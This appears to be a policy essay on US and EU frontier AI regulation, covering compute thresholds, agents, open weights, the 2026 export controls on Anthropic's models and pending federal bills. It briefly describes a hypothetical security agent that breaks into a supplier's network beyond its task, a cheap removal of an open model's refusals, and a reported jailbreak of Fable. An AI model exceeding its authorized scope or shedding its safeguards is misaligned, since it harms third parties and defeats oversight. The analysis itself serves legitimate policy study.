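It is probably most practical to use compute or spending to decide which developers must run the tests, and the results to decide what precautions are needed. The July bill does this in part, because it requires developers to explain in their safety plans how they will judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It does not address models below the threshold.

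### The EU's layers

The EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates uses and models in the same statute.

| Layer | Trigger | Main effect | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | Use, such as scoring citizens' social behavior | Prohibition | February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | Use in areas such as hiring and credit, or in products such as medical devices | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | Originally August 2026 for most uses; the EU has moved to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
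| Transparency | Use in chatbots and deepfakes, among others | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 for most duties |
| General-purpose models | A model's generality | Documentation and copyright duties | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Highly advanced capabilities | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

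In the last layer, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as test results and the number of users, and can raise or lower the threshold.

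This is a better design than a fixed number that the regulator can only raise. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, the lower threshold, at a tenth of the compute, gains only about 15 months. The power to designate particular models matters more, because the Commission could use it on a distilled model or on one that becomes dangerous when it reasons for a long time.

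Combining layers also combines their burdens. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the rules on uses are often the more burdensome layer because they bind many more people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs and services. They argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

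That is a good argument against HB 1709 but a weaker one against having separate layers of rules for models and uses, because a legislature can write a narrower rule on uses. Colorado did this when it limited SB 189 to software that materially influences the decision. The European timetable also suggests that the layers can proceed separately. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule, even though the EU moved to delay most of the duties on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

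The United States would also have layers if Congress passed a frontier law, but in different places, with developer duties in the federal statute and most duties about use in state law or with agencies such as the FDA. The European approach makes it easier to say what happens when a product moves from one layer to another. For example, an employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties.

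### When the model is an agent

Suppose a start-up rents a frontier model and builds a security agent around it. The start-up writes the instructions, gives the agent a memory and a set of hacking tools, and lets it run for hours without approval. A manufacturer hires the agent to test its own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network instead.

Three companies contributed to this. The developer gave the model its skill, the start-up gave it tools and the freedom to act, and the manufacturer gave it a goal. A rule on the model would cover the developer, and a rule on deployment would cover the start-up. The manufacturer could be a deployer or only a user, depending on the statute. If the supplier sued for negligence, a court could divide the blame according to what each company did, without first classifying them.

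The July bill does not make the sorting easier, because it gives "artificial intelligence model" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence," which an earlier federal law defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under that definition, the start-up could argue that it only uses a model, while a regulator could say that the whole agent is one. The bill's compute threshold would still be hard to apply to a group of agents. If 200 small models work together on a task and each took 10^24 operations to train, none is a frontier model, whatever the group can do.

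*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises the further difficulty that agents may keep learning while people use them. A model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations that kept adjusting its weights, using 10^23 operations a day, would pass 10^26 after three weeks and become a frontier model without a new release. If each customer's copy learned separately, it isn't obvious whose operations the developer should add up.

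The paper proposes regulating agents by how independently they operate. That trigger is clearly connected to the harm, since an agent that must ask permission before each step is less likely to end up in a supplier's network. But it would also cover many harmless programs, such as one that sorts photographs all night, so a legislature would need to consider what the agent can access as well as how long it runs.

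The July bill does handle one part of this problem sensibly. A new feature can count as a "substantial modification" of a frontier model if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that gave its own model hacking tools might therefore have to publish a new transparency report, even without retraining the model.

### When anyone can download the weights

The categories of developer, deployer and user are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because one person at home can be all three. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Someone else then uses 10^22 operations to remove the model's refusals and posts the altered version, which thousands of people download.

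The company has frontier duties under the July bill, and releasing weights is one of the bill's examples of a substantial modification. Once the weights are released, the company can't see what people ask their private copies or withdraw those copies. If the Secretary of Commerce ordered a suspension, the company could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working.

The stranger's duties are less clear. Under the Commission's guidelines for the EU's AI Act, someone who alters a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. The stranger used one part in 20,000. This threshold spares a university that adapts a model for its own research from a provider's duties, but it also exempts dangerous changes that take little compute. The July bill is unclear on whether the stranger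 would have to count the original training.

Testing before release is therefore more important for these models, but also harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that an auditor who only sends questions and reads the answers can't assess what the model might do after someone modifies it. The auditor needs full access and should probably try removing the safeguards.

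Some critics expect such demands to drive developers away from open release. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* says that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open-source releases and pushes American start-ups and researchers toward Chinese open models. a16z invests in companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and the podcast's notes give no figures. The concern about foreign models is still reasonable, because if Congress made American developers hold back their weights, it would have little power to stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model.

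One response is to set conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends deciding at each level of capability whether a developer can safely publish the weights and what extra safeguards that would require. Most open models could continue as before under such a rule. But the rule would bind only developers within the law's reach, and regulators would again face the problem of measuring capability.

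Another response is to regulate the companies that run open models for other people. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A hosting company may not have trained a model and may not know what its customers are building, so neither "developer" nor "deployer" describes it well. But it could see if one account had sent 4,000 requests about breaking into hospitals. This rule would also miss anyone with enough chips to run a model at home.

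Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favor making society more resilient as well as aligning models and limiting their spread. On that view, Congress should also fund measures such as faster software repairs at hospitals, which protect patients whether an attacker uses a rented frontier model or a free one. Such measures need no legal definition of a model. They would not replace testing, because hospitals need to know what the next generation of models can do, and for unreleased models that information comes mostly from the developers.

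## What can federal AI rules reach today, and what would the pending bills add?

Frontier developers have no statutory duty to let the federal government test a model before they release it. The Trump administration has gained early access anyway, through a voluntary program announced on June 2, 2026 and an export-control order issued ten days later. The bills now in Congress would put such powers into statute.

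### The June order on pre-release access

The White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in response to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in April. Section 3 requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models."

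The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. For example, if a developer planned to give banks a model on September 1, the government could start testing it on August 2, and the public might not get it until much later.

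The order measures a dangerous ability directly, whereas the frontier bills use training computation as a stand-in. The order could therefore cover a model trained with 10^25 operations if it hacked well enough. But because the test is secret, developers can't check whether their models are covered. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public measure of computing or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review.

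An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day access period. The White House canceled a signing ceremony after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Lawfare reported a worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system. The final order says that section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing, and Frazier called the section "conspicuously hands-off." The order could hardly have made the system mandatory because, as Just Security pointed out, it invokes no statute that would support doing so.

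Officials completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. These are probably models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. The exemption for American open-weight models may help them compete with Chinese ones, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

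### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5, which was public, and Mythos 5, the stronger cybersecurity model underneath it. The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

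The two sides gave very different reasons for the order. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

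The letter contained no details of the security concern, so the two accounts are hard to compare. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That fits Anthropic's account somewhat better, although officials may have known something about Fable that they did not disclose.

On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic return Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the export controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* adds that Lutnick cited a review of "diversion risks," the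 danger that controlled technology will reach people who shouldn't have it. Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needed a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

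Export rules are hard to apply to chatbots because a customer who uses one never receives the model. If a company in Ohio reveals controlled technology to a visiting French engineer, the rules treat this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreign customer's question probably does not, because the customer sees neither the weights nor the source code. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

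Commerce's best reply is that access to Fable might be almost as useful as its weights if a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the rule on deemed exports still excludes object code. It would be odd to treat the possibility of slow, imperfect copying as a release for access to a model but not for object code.

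Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Detailed instructions for building cyberattack software might qualify. But the letter restricted whole models and identified no such answers. It also covered foreign nationals from every country, although one of the regulations it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China.

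In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests that many members also thought existing law did not clearly cover such use. On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic letter, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

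Even if Commerce was right about the law, export controls are poorly suited to making models safe because they restrict only foreigners. A developer that could verify its users' nationality could comply with the same letter and still serve every American, including a criminal using the same jailbreak.

### Does the government now license frontier models?

In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a developer may share a model with a foreign government.

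*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, lays out Conner's full argument. Companies saw what happened to Anthropic and could guess what might follow a refusal, even though no single step created a license. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky.

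A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve model releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cited two people who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves.

Conner's description is fair for a few companies' most capable closed models, as long as those companies believe the government will retaliate if they refuse. Other developers can release models without asking anyone, and even these companies could refuse and go to court, where the government would have to defend an untested theory of export law. The companies in this system have to wait for permission without the published standards and right to appeal that would come with an ordinary license.

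The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries about political abuse, such as a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. It still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Anthropic also favors a power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. The main disagreement is therefore about who should control this power and under what rules.

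### The September accord

On September 29, President Trump signed a separate safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that has no penalties for missed deadlines, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

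On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. The January deadlines cover control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If a company falsely claimed in public to have kept one of these promises, the FTC could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive. It would have a much weaker case against a company that missed a deadline but made no false claim.

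### What these powers leave out

None of these measures sets rules on privacy, copyright or harm to consumers. The NSA's tests cover hacking, so a model could pass them and still encourage a teenager to self-harm or reveal a patient's diagnosis. The framework also does nothing for a job applicant rejected by a small résumé-ranking program, or for a novelist whose books a developer copied. According to the law firm DWT (2026), the June order does not address preemption of state AI laws or a national disclosure standard, both of which the administration had wanted six months earlier.

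Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into a computer, whatever model they use. The prosecutions would rely on existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This could help some victims, but it creates no new crime and no duty for the company that supplied the AI. People harmed by AI in other ways still depend on the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration, the courts and the states.

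The Anthropic order nonetheless had a large effect on ordinary uses. A hospital that used Fable to draft appointment letters lost access to it for nearly three weeks, although nobody had objected to that use.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has four stages:

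1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, and must explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
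3. If the danger continues, the Secretary can issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable for up to 90 days at a time, but only after a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on March 1 and requests a hearing on March 11. The Secretary must rule by April 10 and issue a final order by April 15, or the provisional order lapses. Until there is a final order, the developer can bring only constitutional claims to court. Six weeks is a long time for a company to lose its main product without ordinary court review, and more than twice as long as Anthropic lost Fable. But the developer would know what it was accused of, because even a provisional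 order must describe the dangerous conduct and set conditions for lifting the restrictions.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order would also cover altered versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, which partly closes the gap that distillation creates in the compute threshold. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them, so an unrelated party who had distilled the model independently would not be bound.

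Whether the Secretary could have used this power against Fable depends on whose account is right. A few minor vulnerabilities that other models can also find would fall far short of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that made a cyber weapon work might meet it if the weapon could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Section 8(l), which rules out other federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, would probably not end the use of export controls. Commerce could justify them on a different ground, that it was worried about foreign intelligence services obtaining the technology.

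Trahan's November revisions also propose corrective orders, which could fill a gap in the July bill. That bill lets a verification organization recommend that a very large developer fix a weakness, and the developer must respond in writing, but the bill does not clearly require the fix. The government would have little power to require it except in an emergency. A corrective order would presumably let the government require the fix while the model stayed in use.

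### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two newer proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah). The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | What the developer needs before release |
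| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, November revisions | Independent verification organizations | No federal approval, and no binding federal safety standards to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company | A model that meets government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block the release |

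All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's informal practice into law. A developer would then know it needed approval and could point to the statute if officials demanded something else.

The SAFE AI Act would apply before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. That matters for incidents such as OpenAI's Australian breach, which happened during a company test. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how quickly a developer's models gain capability, limit the inputs to their development, or require a set level of human oversight. Together, these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

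Its liability rule may reach furthest into the subjects that frontier bills usually leave out. The rule would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it sets no minimum damage, it would cover many harms far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. For example, if a manufacturer's AI security agent broke into a supplier's network without anyone intending it and caused $400,000 in damage, the supplier would have a strong claim against the developer as a third party. If the agent had copied the supplier's customer records, the rule might also work as a privacy remedy.

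Other harms fit the rule less well. A novelist whose books went into the training data would be complaining about a choice the company's employees made, not an action by the model. A rejected job applicant is a third party, but the employer wanted the model to rank applicants, so the dispute would be about whether the bias counts as an unintended action. A teenager harmed by a chatbot is its user, and a court might not consider a user a third party. So the rule could extend a frontier law to some smaller harms, especially those that AI agents cause, but it wouldn't replace laws on copyright, hiring or children's chatbots. Its exact reach will depend on how the sponsors define an unintended action.

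### What share of state AI laws concerns frontier safety?

The share of state AI laws that address frontier safety gives a rough measure of the exclusions. The National Conference of State Legislatures found in mid-2025 that 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures that year. California and New York enacted their frontier laws later in 2025, so those laws have to be added to both the frontier safety count and the total.

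Only an upper limit is available for 2026. MultiState counted 12 states that passed companion chatbot laws in the first half of the year. Colorado's law on automated decisions and California's September bill on teenagers and chatbots bring the total to 14 laws on particular uses or audiences. Illinois's SB 315 is the only new frontier law in this tally.

| Year | AI measures in the tally | Frontier-safety laws | Share |
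| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | About 102 | 2 | About 2% |
| 2026 | At least 15 | 1 | At most about 7% |

The true shares are probably lower. The 2025 figure leaves out other AI laws that states enacted after mid-year, including California's law on companion chatbots, and the 2026 figure leaves out laws on most other subjects. But if another state passed a frontier law in 2026, the 7% limit would be too low.

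It is harder to say how much of the remainder concerns privacy, copyright, procurement or particular uses of AI. In the 2026 tally all 14 other laws do, but only because the tally consists mainly of chatbot laws. The 2025 count is broader and includes an Arkansas law on who owns AI-generated content, a New York requirement that state agencies publish an inventory of their automated decision tools, and a North Dakota ban on using AI-powered robots to stalk people. It also includes measures that regulate nobody, such as a New Jersey resolution urging AI companies to protect whistleblowers voluntarily. The excluded subjects therefore account for most, but not all, of the other 98%.

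The number of laws is also a poor measure of their importance. SB 53, which binds companies whose models hundreds of millions of people use, counts the same as the North Dakota ban. The figures do show that a federal law limited to frontier safety would leave the great majority of state AI legislation without a federal counterpart.

### Prospects in the next Congress

The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so the sponsors will probably need some Republican support. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

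Congress has struggled to move even bills with well-known sponsors. In September, Republican senators John Kennedy and Josh Hawley and independent senator Bernie Sanders had AI proposals that ranged from a kill switch to a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of them to advance.

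A compromise might also bring preemption back. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That would be closer than any of the three newer proposals to what the White House has asked for. It would also conflict with a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, which asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. The groups called these a minimum and said Congress should separately consider extra safety rules for children's chatbots, so even some of the strongest supporters of a frontier law do not expect it to cover everything.

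Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The administration has some reason to want a statute, since its authority to use export controls is doubtful. But a statute would also bring deadlines, written findings and court review, none of which limits the current framework. Trump can already get most of what he wants by asking, so he may see little benefit in accepting those limits, particularly if the bill left stronger state laws in place.

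Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the delayed measures would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office.
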